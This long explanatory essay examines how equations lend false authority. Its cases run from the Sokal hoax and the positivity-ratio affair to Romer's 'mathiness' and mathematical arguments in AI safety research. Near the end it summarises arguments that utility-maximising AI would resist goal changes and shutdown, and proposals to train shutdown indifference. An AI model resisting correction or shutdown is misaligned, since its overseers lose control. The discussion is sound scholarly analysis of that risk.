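Lang's skill at spotting false precision didn't make him reliable on other subjects. In the 1990s he wrongly argued that the evidence that HIV causes AIDS was faulty, a position the Princeton Alumni Weekly recalled in its memorial.

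### The *Social Text* hoax

In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity", by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. Sokal argued, apparently in earnest, that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct and that quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to reconcile quantum theory with gravity, supports progressive politics.

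Much of the argument relies on puns. For example, set theory has an axiom of equality (sets with the same members are the same set) and an axiom of choice (given any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member from each). Sokal linked these to liberal feminists' demands for legal equality and for "choice" on abortion, though the axioms and the demands have only the words in common.

Sokal had submitted the article in late 1994. *Social Text* did not use outside referees then, and its editors did not consult a physicist. They asked him to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes. He refused, and they put the article aside until they prepared a special issue on the "science wars", a quarrel between scientists and their academic critics. When the issue came out, Sokal revealed in the magazine *Lingua Franca* that the article was a parody.

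Two of the editors, Bruce Robbins and Andrew Ross, replied in the same magazine. They said they had found the article a little hokey but had taken it for a scientist's sincere attempt to find support in postmodern philosophy. They accused Sokal of a breach of trust. One colleague suspected that the article had been sincere and that his confession was a change of heart.

The hoax showed that these editors would publish absurd statements about physics and mathematics by a physicist who shared their politics. It couldn't show how common this was, because Sokal sent one article to one journal. It also couldn't show what persuaded the editors. They may have trusted the equations, the author's job or the agreeable conclusion, and Sokal didn't send anyone a version without the physics for comparison.

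Sokal later wrote that the article's publication alone proved little except that a few editors had failed at their job. He thought its content was more telling, since many of the silliest passages were genuine quotations from famous writers.

### Lacan's square root of minus one

Sokal and the Belgian physicist Jean Bricmont examined such quotations at length in *Impostures intellectuelles* (1997), published in Britain as *Intellectual Impostures*. They argued that the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, the literary theorist Julia Kristeva and several others had used topology, set theory or physics without a mapping, meaning an explanation of how it applied to their subjects, and often without understanding it. They did not claim to judge psychoanalysis or literary theory as a whole.

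Lacan took from linguistics the distinction between a signifier (a word, say) and what it signifies. He wrote them as S over s, with a bar between them. In an essay of 1960 he treats the bar as a division sign and writes

S/s = s.

He then sets S equal to −1, which gives s² = −1, so s = √−1. A little later he calls the erectile organ "equivalent to the √−1 of the signification produced above".

The algebra is correct, but the bar between the word and its meaning was only part of the layout of a diagram, and Lacan doesn't explain how anyone could divide one by the other. He chose −1 because this particular signifier stands for something missing, but −2 would express a lack equally well and give a different answer.

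Kristeva contrasted ordinary logic, with its values 0 and 1, with a poetic logic that runs from 0 to 2 and has "the power of the continuum". In set theory, that phrase refers to the size of the infinite set of points on a line. The interval from 0 to 1 already has that size, and extending it to 2 does not make it larger in this sense, because doubling every number from 0 to 1 produces every number from 0 to 2 exactly once.

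Defenders replied that the mathematics was a metaphor, so a mathematician's standards did not apply. Writers may use metaphors, but a metaphor does not have the authority of a theorem. Sokal and Bricmont answered that a metaphor usually explains something unfamiliar in terms of something familiar, and few readers of psychoanalysis are familiar with imaginary numbers.

Lacan himself rejected the defence, at least for his topology. When someone at a conference in Baltimore in 1966 asked whether his diagrams were analogies, he answered that the torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, really exists and is "exactly the structure of the neurotic".

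### The Bogdanov papers

Physics journals were vulnerable too. Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who had presented popular science programmes on French television, earned doctorates from the University of Burgundy and published several papers about the origin of the universe in refereed journals, including *Classical and Quantum Gravity* and *Annals of Physics*. In October 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that the brothers had reversed Sokal's hoax by submitting deliberate nonsense to physics journals, but the Bogdanovs insisted that they were serious.

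Physicists who then read the papers closely found real technical terms in sentences that made no sense. In one passage, the brothers assert that the plane in which Foucault's pendulum swings must be aligned with the initial singularity, the beginning of the universe. But in standard cosmology the Big Bang did not happen at a particular place, so there is no direction in which a pendulum could align with it.

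The editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* admitted that the paper they had published did not meet the journal's standards. Roman Jackiw, an eminent physicist who had examined Igor's thesis, told *The New York Times* that it showed "some originality and some familiarity with the jargon".

Unlike the editors of *Social Text*, the physics editors had used expert referees. The most likely explanation is that the papers drew on several specialised fields at once, and referees who couldn't follow some part of the argument assumed somebody else could. A handful of papers is little evidence of how often this happens, but it refutes the idea that only people without mathematical training are at risk.

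### The critical positivity ratio

In November 2011 Nick Brown, a part-time master's student in psychology at the University of East London, e-mailed Sokal about a paper that reminded him of *Intellectual Impostures*. *Physics envy in psychology* (Sokal, 2015) reproduces the e-mail. Brown described himself as "just this grad student with no qualifications or credentials" and enclosed two pages of mathematical criticism.

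The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the consultant Marcial Losada had published the paper in *American Psychologist* in 2005. They claimed that people flourish if they have between 2.9013 and 11.6346 positive emotions for every negative one, and languish otherwise. They applied the same limits to individuals, couples and groups of any size. By April 2013, 322 scholarly works had cited the paper, and Fredrickson had devoted a chapter of a popular book to the lower limit.

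Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, traced that figure back to a theory of heated fluids. (Harris Friedman is a psychologist.) When a layer of fluid is hot enough underneath, warm fluid rises, cool fluid sinks, and the layer turns over in rolls. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz started from the standard equations of fluid flow and simplified them to three:

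dX/dτ = σ(Y − X)

dY/dτ = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dτ = XY − bZ

Here X describes how fast the fluid turns over, Y and Z describe its temperature differences, and τ is time on a convenient scale. The constant σ compares the fluid's viscosity with its ability to conduct heat, b depends on the shape of the rolls, and r measures how strongly the heating drives the motion. When r is below 1, the fluid comes to rest. With moderately larger values it can roll steadily. The steady rolling becomes unstable at

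r = σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1),

and beyond that value the motion becomes irregular, or chaotic. Lorenz used σ = 10 and b = 8/3, which another scientist, Barry Saltzman, had picked the year before as convenient illustrations. They give a critical r of about 24.74.

The path from there to human happiness took three papers.

1. In 1999 Losada reported on 60 business teams of eight people, whose meetings he had observed in a laboratory. He renamed X as the balance of inquiry and advocacy, Y as the balance of attention to others and to oneself, and Z as the ratio of positive to negative remarks. For r he used a count of "nexi", apparently the pairs of team members whose behaviour was strongly correlated. It averaged 32 in high-performing teams, 22 in medium ones and 18 in low ones.
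2. In 2004 Losada and Emily Heaphy noted that Z equals r − 1 at the points of steady rolling, which gave 31 for the high-performing teams. The teams' actual ratio of positive to negative remarks was 5.614. Losada and Heaphy therefore subtracted 16, which they described as the starting value of Z, and divided by 8/3. That gave 5.625.
3. In 2005 Fredrickson and Losada put the critical r through the same steps: (24.7368 − 1 − 16) ÷ 8/3 = 2.9013.

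Brown and colleagues show that the result is exactly 441/152, and that it depends entirely on the constants. If Saltzman had chosen σ = 16, the fluid would have behaved much the same, but the threshold for human flourishing would have been 4.17. Losada and Heaphy also had no reason to subtract 16, their starting value, because the starting value doesn't affect the critical value of r. If they had started from 15, the threshold would have been 3.28.

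The 2004 formula fits the data well. For the medium and low teams it gives 1.875 and 0.375, and the observed ratios were 1.855 and 0.363. But a straight line with an adjustable height and slope can pass through any two points, so only the third point tests the formula. The fit does not depend on the Lorenz equations, and at best it suggests that better-connected teams made proportionally more positive remarks.

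Brown and colleagues also list what researchers must do before applying differential equations of this kind:

- Define variables that change smoothly over time.
- Give reasons to think that outside influences on those variables are negligible.
- Do the same for chance.
- Show that the rate of change depends only on present values, with no memory of the past.
- Justify the particular equations and constants.

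Researchers may also guess the equations and then produce strong evidence that the data obey them. Losada did neither, and he published no record of how X, Y and Z changed over time in any meeting. In his simulation of a high-performing team, the supposed ratio of positive to negative remarks swings between about 10 and 50, while the real teams averaged 5.6.

Losada gave one reason for using fluid dynamics. Lorenz's r is based on a quantity that Losada described as the ratio of buoyancy to viscosity, and he had noticed that good teams worked in a "buoyant" atmosphere while poor ones seemed stuck in a "viscous" one. Losada was seriously making the same kind of argument that Sokal's parody made about the axiom of choice.

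The upper limit of 11.6346 also involves a plain mathematical error. Fredrickson and Losada equated flourishing with chaos and apparently believed that chaos in the Lorenz equations ends when r reaches about 48, but it continues, with interruptions, until r is at least about 200.

Several psychologists defended the modelling, or at least the attempt at it. Raimo Hämäläinen and two colleagues agreed that the use of Lorenz's equations lacked justification, but argued that physicists also get their models by fitting equations to data. In *Positive Psychology and Romantic Scientism* (2014), Brown, Sokal and Friedman replied that Lorenz had derived his equations from well-tested laws of fluid motion. Losada's equations lacked the mapping to real quantities that this derivation gave Lorenz's.

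### What Fredrickson withdrew and what she kept

*American Psychologist* rejected the critique within ten days. After an appeal, the editor-in-chief reversed the decision in three hours. The journal published the critique in 2013 and Fredrickson's response, *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, the same year. She wrote that she had "neither the expertise nor the insight" to defend Losada's mathematics on her own, and Losada chose not to reply. Fredrickson and Losada then issued a correction that withdrew the model and the predictions based on it, but not the rest of their paper.

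Fredrickson still defended the claim that a higher ratio is better "within bounds". The 2005 paper had some evidence that higher ratios are better, from two samples of students who reported their emotions every day for 28 days. In one sample, the average ratio was 3.2 among students classed as flourishing and 2.3 among the others. In the other sample, the averages were 3.4 and 2.1. Brown and his co-authors had never disputed that happier people tend to do better.

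Fredrickson also wrote that a tipping point merited further testing, and noted that in both samples the average ratios of flourishing and non-flourishing students lay on either side of 2.9. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, answered that this is no evidence of a threshold, because two averages will lie on either side of some number under almost any theory. Fredrickson told them that the raw data no longer existed, so they used the published statistics to estimate that about 36% of the students who were not flourishing had ratios above 2.9013, when almost none should have if there were a sharp threshold there.

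Fredrickson's other evidence included a study of 595 Portuguese shop workers, in which supervisors' ratings of creativity rose with the positivity ratio and then declined slightly. Brown and colleagues found no sudden change in those data and attributed most of the curve to the use of a ratio. Creativity ratings stopped at 5, but a ratio can grow without limit, so the line had to flatten somewhere. Going from three positive emotions per negative one to six doubles the ratio but raises the positive share of all emotions only from 75% to 86%. Creativity ratings plotted against that share formed an almost straight line.

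A study of 239 adults that Fredrickson cited as support also counts against a universal threshold. She acknowledged that even its languishing middle-aged and older participants had ratios of about 3 or more.

Fredrickson told her university's student newspaper why she had originally trusted Losada: "His past work had been peer-reviewed and I accepted it as valid" (*UNC psychology professor reacts to criticism of research*, The Daily Tar Heel, 2013). Scientists have to rely on one another in this way, but it works only if somebody has checked the work. Some people had checked Losada's work, but psychologists kept citing the number even after Hämäläinen and two colleagues wrote in 2008 that the reasoning behind his equations was unclear and the mathematician Andrés Navas published a critique in French in 2011.

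The number has also stayed in use since it was withdrawn. Losada told the same newspaper that new data from hundreds of teams supported a threshold of 3. *Positivity Ratio and Well-Being Among Teachers* (Rusu and Colomeischi, 2020) still introduced 2.9 as a critical value that separates flourishing people from the rest. In June 2026 the website for Fredrickson's book *Positivity* still carried the claim that 80% of Americans fall short of the 3-to-1 ratio "that predicts flourishing". Other researchers have kept the ratio but dropped the threshold. *From wisdom to efficacy*, a 2025 study of university students, treated the ratio as a continuous score and checked the results by subtracting negative emotion from positive instead of dividing.

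## Mathiness and experiments on how equations persuade readers, 2008 to 2026

Alan Sokal's hoax had no version without the physics for comparison. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) made that kind of comparison, using two ordinary research abstracts with and without an added equation. Kimmo Eriksson, a Swedish mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people there held mathematics in too much awe.

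### An equation with no meaning

Eriksson recruited 200 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, and paid each 50 cents. All said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research reports. They read two abstracts from good journals, one about how islanders in the Torres Strait share food and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100.

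Half of the participants saw an extra sentence at the end of the food abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the prison abstract. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects":

TPP = T₀ − fT₀d_f² − fT_Pd_f

Eriksson had adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

For each person, Eriksson subtracted the rating of the unaltered abstract from the rating of the altered one. If people preferred the food study by five points regardless of the extra sentence, that preference would add five points to the difference in half the sample and subtract five in the other half, so it would cancel out. The average difference therefore measures the effect of the extra sentence. The 95% ranges below follow from his reported standard deviations.

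| Area of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall gain was real but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was at least as large among experienced readers, who had read more than 100 research reports, as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

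The results for the smaller groups call for caution. Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013), a post on a political science site, said that the equation had also impressed people with medical degrees. But there were only 16 of them, and the range for their result runs from a moderate penalty to a gain larger than the one in the humanities.

Eriksson's design also leaves open whether readers were responding to the mathematical symbols or to the extra work they implied. The added sentence said that the researchers had developed a model, and a reader might reasonably give credit for that. A third version, mentioning the same model only in words, would have distinguished the two explanations. The results don't show that mathematical training protects people either, since scientists and humanities graduates differ in many other ways, as Eriksson acknowledges.

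Even the scientists barely lowered their ratings for the nonsense, though anyone used to equations can see that its symbols are undefined. The referees of the Bogdanov papers had a much harder task.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists had already found a similar effect with brain science. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and four colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know it. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans traced this tendency to circuits in the frontal lobes, which explains nothing further.

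Everyone preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. But novices and students taking a neuroscience course also found explanations more satisfying when they contained the irrelevant brain science, which helped the bad explanations most. Neuroscience experts did not share this preference, and Eriksson cites them as a sign that relevant expertise removes the attraction. Unlike Eriksson, Weisberg's team also varied the quality of the reasoning, so they could show that the added science made faulty reasoning harder to notice.

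Several teams reproduced the result. In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor extended it to other sciences. They found that people prefer explanations containing irrelevant "reductive" information, meaning facts about smaller parts or more basic processes, such as a little chemistry in a biology explanation. A 2024 review by Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments on neuroscience and found a small average effect that varied a lot between studies. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing it was.

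These studies don't directly support Eriksson's, because an equation isn't a smaller part of the thing it describes. But an entropy law for AI goals, such as Fadli's, gives readers an equation and an apparent reduction to physics, so it could benefit from both effects.

A better-known 2014 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink should carry little weight. They reported that trivial graphs and a chemical formula made claims about products more persuasive. In 2018, Cornell University concluded that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data. The same year, Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen tried four times to reproduce the effect of the graph and failed.

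### Do equations put readers off?

Biology papers with more equations seem to be cited less, the opposite of what we would expect if equations impressed readers. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the displayed equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and the citations those papers received up to 2011. After adjusting for length and journal, each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations.

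The drop came from non-theoretical papers, which cited a paper 35% less for each additional equation per page. Theoretical papers did not cite equation-heavy papers less, and tended to cite long papers more if they had many equations.

Fawcett and Higginson suggest moving some equations to an appendix, where they found no effect on citations. Their best estimate for appendix equations is close to zero, but the 95% range runs from 35% fewer citations per additional equation to 52% more, so the data can't rule out that equations in an appendix reduce citations as much as equations in the text.

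Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, repeated the analysis but let the effect differ between journals. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory than *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, an additional equation per page was associated with about twice as many citations. Gibbons also pointed out that biologists might not mind equations but simply care less about theory, which would be rational if most new theories turn out to be wrong. Citation counts can't distinguish a lack of interest in theory from a dislike of equations.

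Physicists are a useful comparison because they all have to learn mathematics. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (*Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, 2015) examined 2,000 articles from *Physical Review Letters*. They found that citations fell slightly as equations became denser, but dismissed the fall because it lay well within their error bars. The bars showed the standard deviation, which describes how much individual papers differ and doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If 400 papers have a standard deviation of 40 citations, the uncertainty in their average is only about 2. Higginson and Fawcett (*Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, 2016) ran a proper statistical test on the same data and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (*Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, 2016) correctly answered that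 a correlation would not show that equations cause the loss.

The small positive effect in the experiment is compatible with the negative correlation in citation records. Eriksson paid people to read an abstract and judge it, whereas a biologist looking for something to cite can put a difficult paper aside, perhaps while believing that it must be very good. *Six personas to adopt when framing theoretical research questions in biology* notes that most biologists get little training in mathematical theory, so they have reason to find mathematical papers difficult. The amount of mathematics also differs greatly, from one equation at the end of an abstract to several on every page.

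Referees are in much the same position as Eriksson's participants, since they have agreed to read the paper and must judge it. If his result applies to them, adding equations could help a paper get published but then reduce the number of people who read it.

### Romer's charge of mathiness

In 2015 the economist Paul Romer, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on growth, accused several prominent colleagues of "mathiness." *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* defines this as a style that mixes words and symbols, as real mathematical theory does, but leaves "ample room for slippage" between them.

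The quarrel was about who gets paid for ideas. If the number of bicycles a workshop makes is the square root of the product of its machines and workers, then 100 of each make 100 bicycles, and one more machine or worker would add about half a bicycle. In a perfectly competitive market, where every firm takes prices as given, the workshop pays for each machine and each worker the value of what one more would add. The machines then cost 50 bicycles' worth and the workers cost the other 50, so nothing is left to pay whoever designed the bicycle. This follows from Euler's theorem, which applies when doubling all the physical inputs doubles production. Romer concluded that a theory of growth has to give inventors some power over prices. He thought that his opponents were using loose mathematics to defend the assumption of price-taking.

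Romer's most detailed example is a 2014 paper by Benjamin Moll and Robert Lucas, his former thesis adviser. In their model, people become more productive by learning from others who know more. Growth can continue forever only if somebody is always further ahead, so Lucas and Moll assume that knowledge at the start has no upper limit. Growth then settles at 2% a year. Because unlimited starting knowledge is hard to believe, they offer an alternative in which knowledge starts out limited but new knowledge arrives at some rate β, which can be arbitrarily low. They call the two versions "observationally equivalent".

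A simple formula, much cruder than their model, shows what goes wrong. Let growth in year T be

g = 2% × (1 − e^(−βT)).

For any β above zero, the growth rate g approaches 2% over time. But at β = 0.01, growth in year 100 is 1.26%, and at β = 0.0001 it is only 0.02%. A low enough β brings growth in any given year arbitrarily close to zero. The limit is therefore 2% if T goes to infinity before β goes to zero, but zero if the order is reversed.

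Romer shows in *Appendix* that the Lucas–Moll economies behave this way. For example, growth in year 300 falls from almost 2% to almost zero as β decreases. Lucas and Moll took the limit over time first. That calculation is correct, but it doesn't make the two versions observationally equivalent, because economists can only observe growth at particular dates. Romer writes that Lucas and Moll published the claim even though he and others had told them about the problem.

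Romer does not count every error as mathiness. In a 2009 paper, Lucas needed the fraction α/γ to be less than 1, but another formula on the same page implies that α = γ + δ, with all three numbers positive, so the fraction must be greater than 1. Romer calls this an ordinary oversight. He was troubled that no colleague, referee or editor had caught it, and took this as a sign that economists had stopped checking the mathematics, though a single missed error is weak evidence for that.

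*in after mathiness of discontent* (2015), a reply to Romer by the economist David Andolfatto, defends a sentence in which Lucas says that putting knowledge into books and machines does not "by itself" produce sustained growth. Romer had called this false because growth does continue in models where new kinds of machine keep appearing. Andolfatto thought that Romer was arguing over English usage and should have criticised the model's logic or its fit to the data. But Romer uses "mathiness" to mean a gap between the English and the mathematics. He also did criticise the logic in the Lucas–Moll case, which Andolfatto doesn't discuss.

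Andolfatto's other argument is stronger. He denied that price-taking was a dogma, and said that he and Glenn MacDonald had built a model in which inventors profit under price-taking because their rivals must pay to imitate them. Waldmann (2015), in *thoughts on eulers theorem denialism*, reports that Romer considered Andolfatto's claims mathematically impossible. In his paper, Romer argues that any such profit is really a payment for some input in fixed supply. Because the model is written in equations, economists can settle that question by working through it.

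Romer feared that mathiness would drive out careful mathematical work, as bad used cars drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Readers who had wasted their time on empty mathematics would stop taking any mathematics seriously, careful authors would gain nothing from their care, and only mathiness would remain. Eriksson's results suggest that this process could be slow, because many readers still rate work more highly when it contains equations.

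### Machine learning papers in 2018

The machine learning researchers Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) borrowed Romer's word in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which describes the field before language models could write researchers' theorems or reviews. They criticise "spurious theorems", which lend authority to experimental results without supporting a paper's main claims. They also criticise claims that are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal, and passing references to theorems of doubtful relevance. Steinhardt includes one of his own papers among the examples.

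Their best example is Adam, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The paper that introduced it contained good experiments and a proof that the method converges on convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a single bowl. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem did not cover Adam's main use. The theorem was also wrong, as Sashank Reddi and two colleagues showed in 2018 with a simple convex problem on which Adam moves toward the worst answer. In their problem, the slope is large and positive on every third step and slightly negative on the other two. Adam divides its steps by the size of recent slopes, so the large slope has little more effect than each small one, and the two small ones together outweigh it.

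Researchers kept using Adam because it trained networks well. Losing the theorem did not weaken that support, so by that test the theorem was decorative. The attempt to repair it was more useful because it identified a way Adam can fail.

Lipton and Steinhardt's evidence that mathematics sways reviewers is much weaker. When Lipton was a young doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, meaning this as a realistic comment on how reviewing works. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest a shortage of experienced reviewers as a possible cause, but call this speculation. The complaint was still familiar enough in 2023 that a parody, *From Zero to Hero*, advised authors to pack their papers with Greek letters and random integrals.

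A direct test would give reviewers, human or AI, the same paper with and without a spurious theorem and compare their scores. Some indirect evidence suggests the theorem would have an effect. In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues found that adding made-up references or attractive formatting to answers could sway both human and AI judges.

Neither Eriksson nor the neuroscience teams used texts about AI safety. Many AI safety researchers have technical degrees, and Eriksson found no effect among people with such degrees. Journalists, officials and politicians also read about AI risk, and they more often resemble the participants who rated a text higher when it included a nonsense equation.

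One of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples comes from writing on AI risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as "optimization power", roughly the skilled effort going into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt object that the equation treats intelligence and optimization power as if each were a single number. Koblitz had made the same objection to Huntington's equations for political instability.

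## How AI safety came to argue in mathematics, 1960 to 2026

Bostrom's equation describes growth that causes further growth. Writers on AI often call the supposed end point of such growth "the singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/x does at x = 0. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois published a formula that placed a singularity at a specific date in human history.

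### A date for infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for humans, because people can communicate and help one another survive. In its simplest form, their assumption is that the growth rate per person is proportional to the number of people, N:

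dN/dt = aN²

The solution is N = 1/[a(t₀ − t)], which becomes infinite at the date t₀. Ordinary exponential growth, dN/dt = aN, never becomes infinite. Fitting a slightly more general version to the data gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. Since 0.87 of a year is about 317 days, infinity fell on Friday, 13 November 2026. But the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the data could not pick out a year, let alone a day.

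The paper also contains an arithmetical slip. With an exponent of 0.99, the population doubles each time 50.3% of the remaining time passes. The paper has 44.5%, which makes the doubling time in 1960 about 30 years instead of 34. The slip does not affect the formula, which gives these mid-year populations:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
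| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For 30 years the formula predicted world population well. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a paper in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates the formula's failure to the 1990s. By 2025 its prediction was too high by a factor of 16, because people had been having fewer children and the equation didn't allow for that.

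Von Foerster and his colleagues knew that the formula had limits. When they ran it backwards, it placed the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its real subject was how a society might control the size of its population. In 1960, however, TIME told its readers that von Foerster foresaw extinction "with earnest and scholarly equations", not as a mystic does.

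### From population to machines

In 1958 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas in essays of 1983 and 1993, where he compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to a black hole because nobody could see past either.

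Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the word "singularity" famous and set a date of 2045. His curves of computing power were mostly exponential, so they had no singularity in the mathematical sense, and he acknowledged that growth would stay finite. By then the word meant very fast change, or change that nobody could predict, but it still sounded like a result from physics.

The original mathematics does help with one question about AI. Suppose that a system's ability I improves itself according to

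dI/dt = 0.1 × Iᵖ,

with I = 1 at the start and time in years. If p = 2, ability becomes infinite in year 10. If p = 1, it reaches only 2.7 by then, and if p = ½ it reaches 2.25. Whether there is an explosion depends on p, which measures how strongly existing ability speeds up further improvement, and people have to estimate that from evidence. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that population growth once drove technology in this way, that the slowdown in births cancelled the singularity, and that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. That is a claim about p, although it also assumes, like Bostrom's equation, that ability is a single number.

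### Mathematics without machines to test

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligent machine would probably kill everyone unless its designers understood in advance how to give it the right goals. No such machine existed to experiment on, so MIRI's researchers turned to decision theory and logic. They called their mathematical study of idealised intelligent agents "agent foundations".

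They also hoped that precise definitions would clear up confusion, and sometimes the definitions did. For example, before calculating the trillionth digit of some number, it seems sensible to give a probability of one in ten to its being 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every logical truth probability 1, so the answer can only be 0 or 1. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI treated probabilities as prices in a market. They called a reasoner acceptable if no efficient trader could make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited loss, and they proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. The mathematics is substantive, because neither the definition nor the algorithm could exist without it. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theorem doesn't show whether any practical AI reasons in a similar way.

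Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, gives the plainest defence of working this way: "I can't do experiments on powerful agents, because they don't exist." Building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. Altair follows the example of Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic general-purpose computer.

The comparison is fair, but its weak point is that researchers have not agreed on what an agent is in the way logicians agreed on what is computable. Turing based his definition on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so he had a familiar example to check it against, and other logicians soon found that very different definitions picked out the same set of computable functions.

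### The argument from coherence

The most influential argument in agent foundations came from economics. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent to exchange any fruit for one it prefers. Starting with a cherry, it pays a trader one cent for a banana, another for an apple, and a third to get the cherry back. After a hundred rounds of these trades, which philosophers call a money pump, the agent has its original cherry and has lost three dollars.

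A capable agent would presumably not let this happen. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s what follows if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
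- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of C.

Under those conditions, one can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would tend to become agents of this kind, since any other kind wastes resources. This mattered for safety because an agent that maximises a utility has a reason to keep itself running and to resist changes to its goals.

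The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish the conclusion on its own. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if the function assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches and 0 to all others. Even the fruit trader is a maximiser if it values trading. Anyone predicting danger must also show that a system's utility depends on the state of the world and not just on its own movements. The later theorems about power-seeking began from the related question of what most reward functions favour.

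The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the conditions themselves in 2023, arguing that money pumps work against circular preferences but don't show that preferences must be complete. Suppose a woman has no preference between working as a baker and working as a nurse, and adding $100 to the baking job doesn't make her prefer it. She isn't indifferent, because if she were, she would prefer whichever job came with the extra $100. A trader might get her to exchange baking plus $100 for nursing, and then nursing for baking without the $100. But she can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule never makes her act against a preference, so incomplete preferences need not cost her anything.

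John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also work on agent theory, replied the same year. They modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. The members could all do better on average by agreeing in advance who gives way in which disputes, and the committee would then act like a single utility maximiser. This is a reason incomplete preferences might not last, but it assumes that something inside the agent can bargain and keep its promises. Whether training produces anything like that is an empirical question.

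In 2024 Thornley proposed using the gap by training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so that they would not give anything up to delay shutdown. The dispute about completeness therefore produced a design that people can test, which the original slogan about coherent agents had not done.

MIRI's public case no longer depends much on the theorem. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) concludes that superintelligence is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior", mainly because companies want systems that pursue goals and because long tasks require such systems. Readers can assess both reasons without knowing what a utility function is.

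### The quarrel over theorems

Defenders of mathematical safety work want guarantees that hold in situations that can't be tested. An AI system might behave well in every test and badly once it is more capable or has more freedom. A theorem about all systems of a certain kind would also cover the new situation. Some defenders add that experiments need a theory, because without one nobody knows how far a result extends beyond the systems tested.

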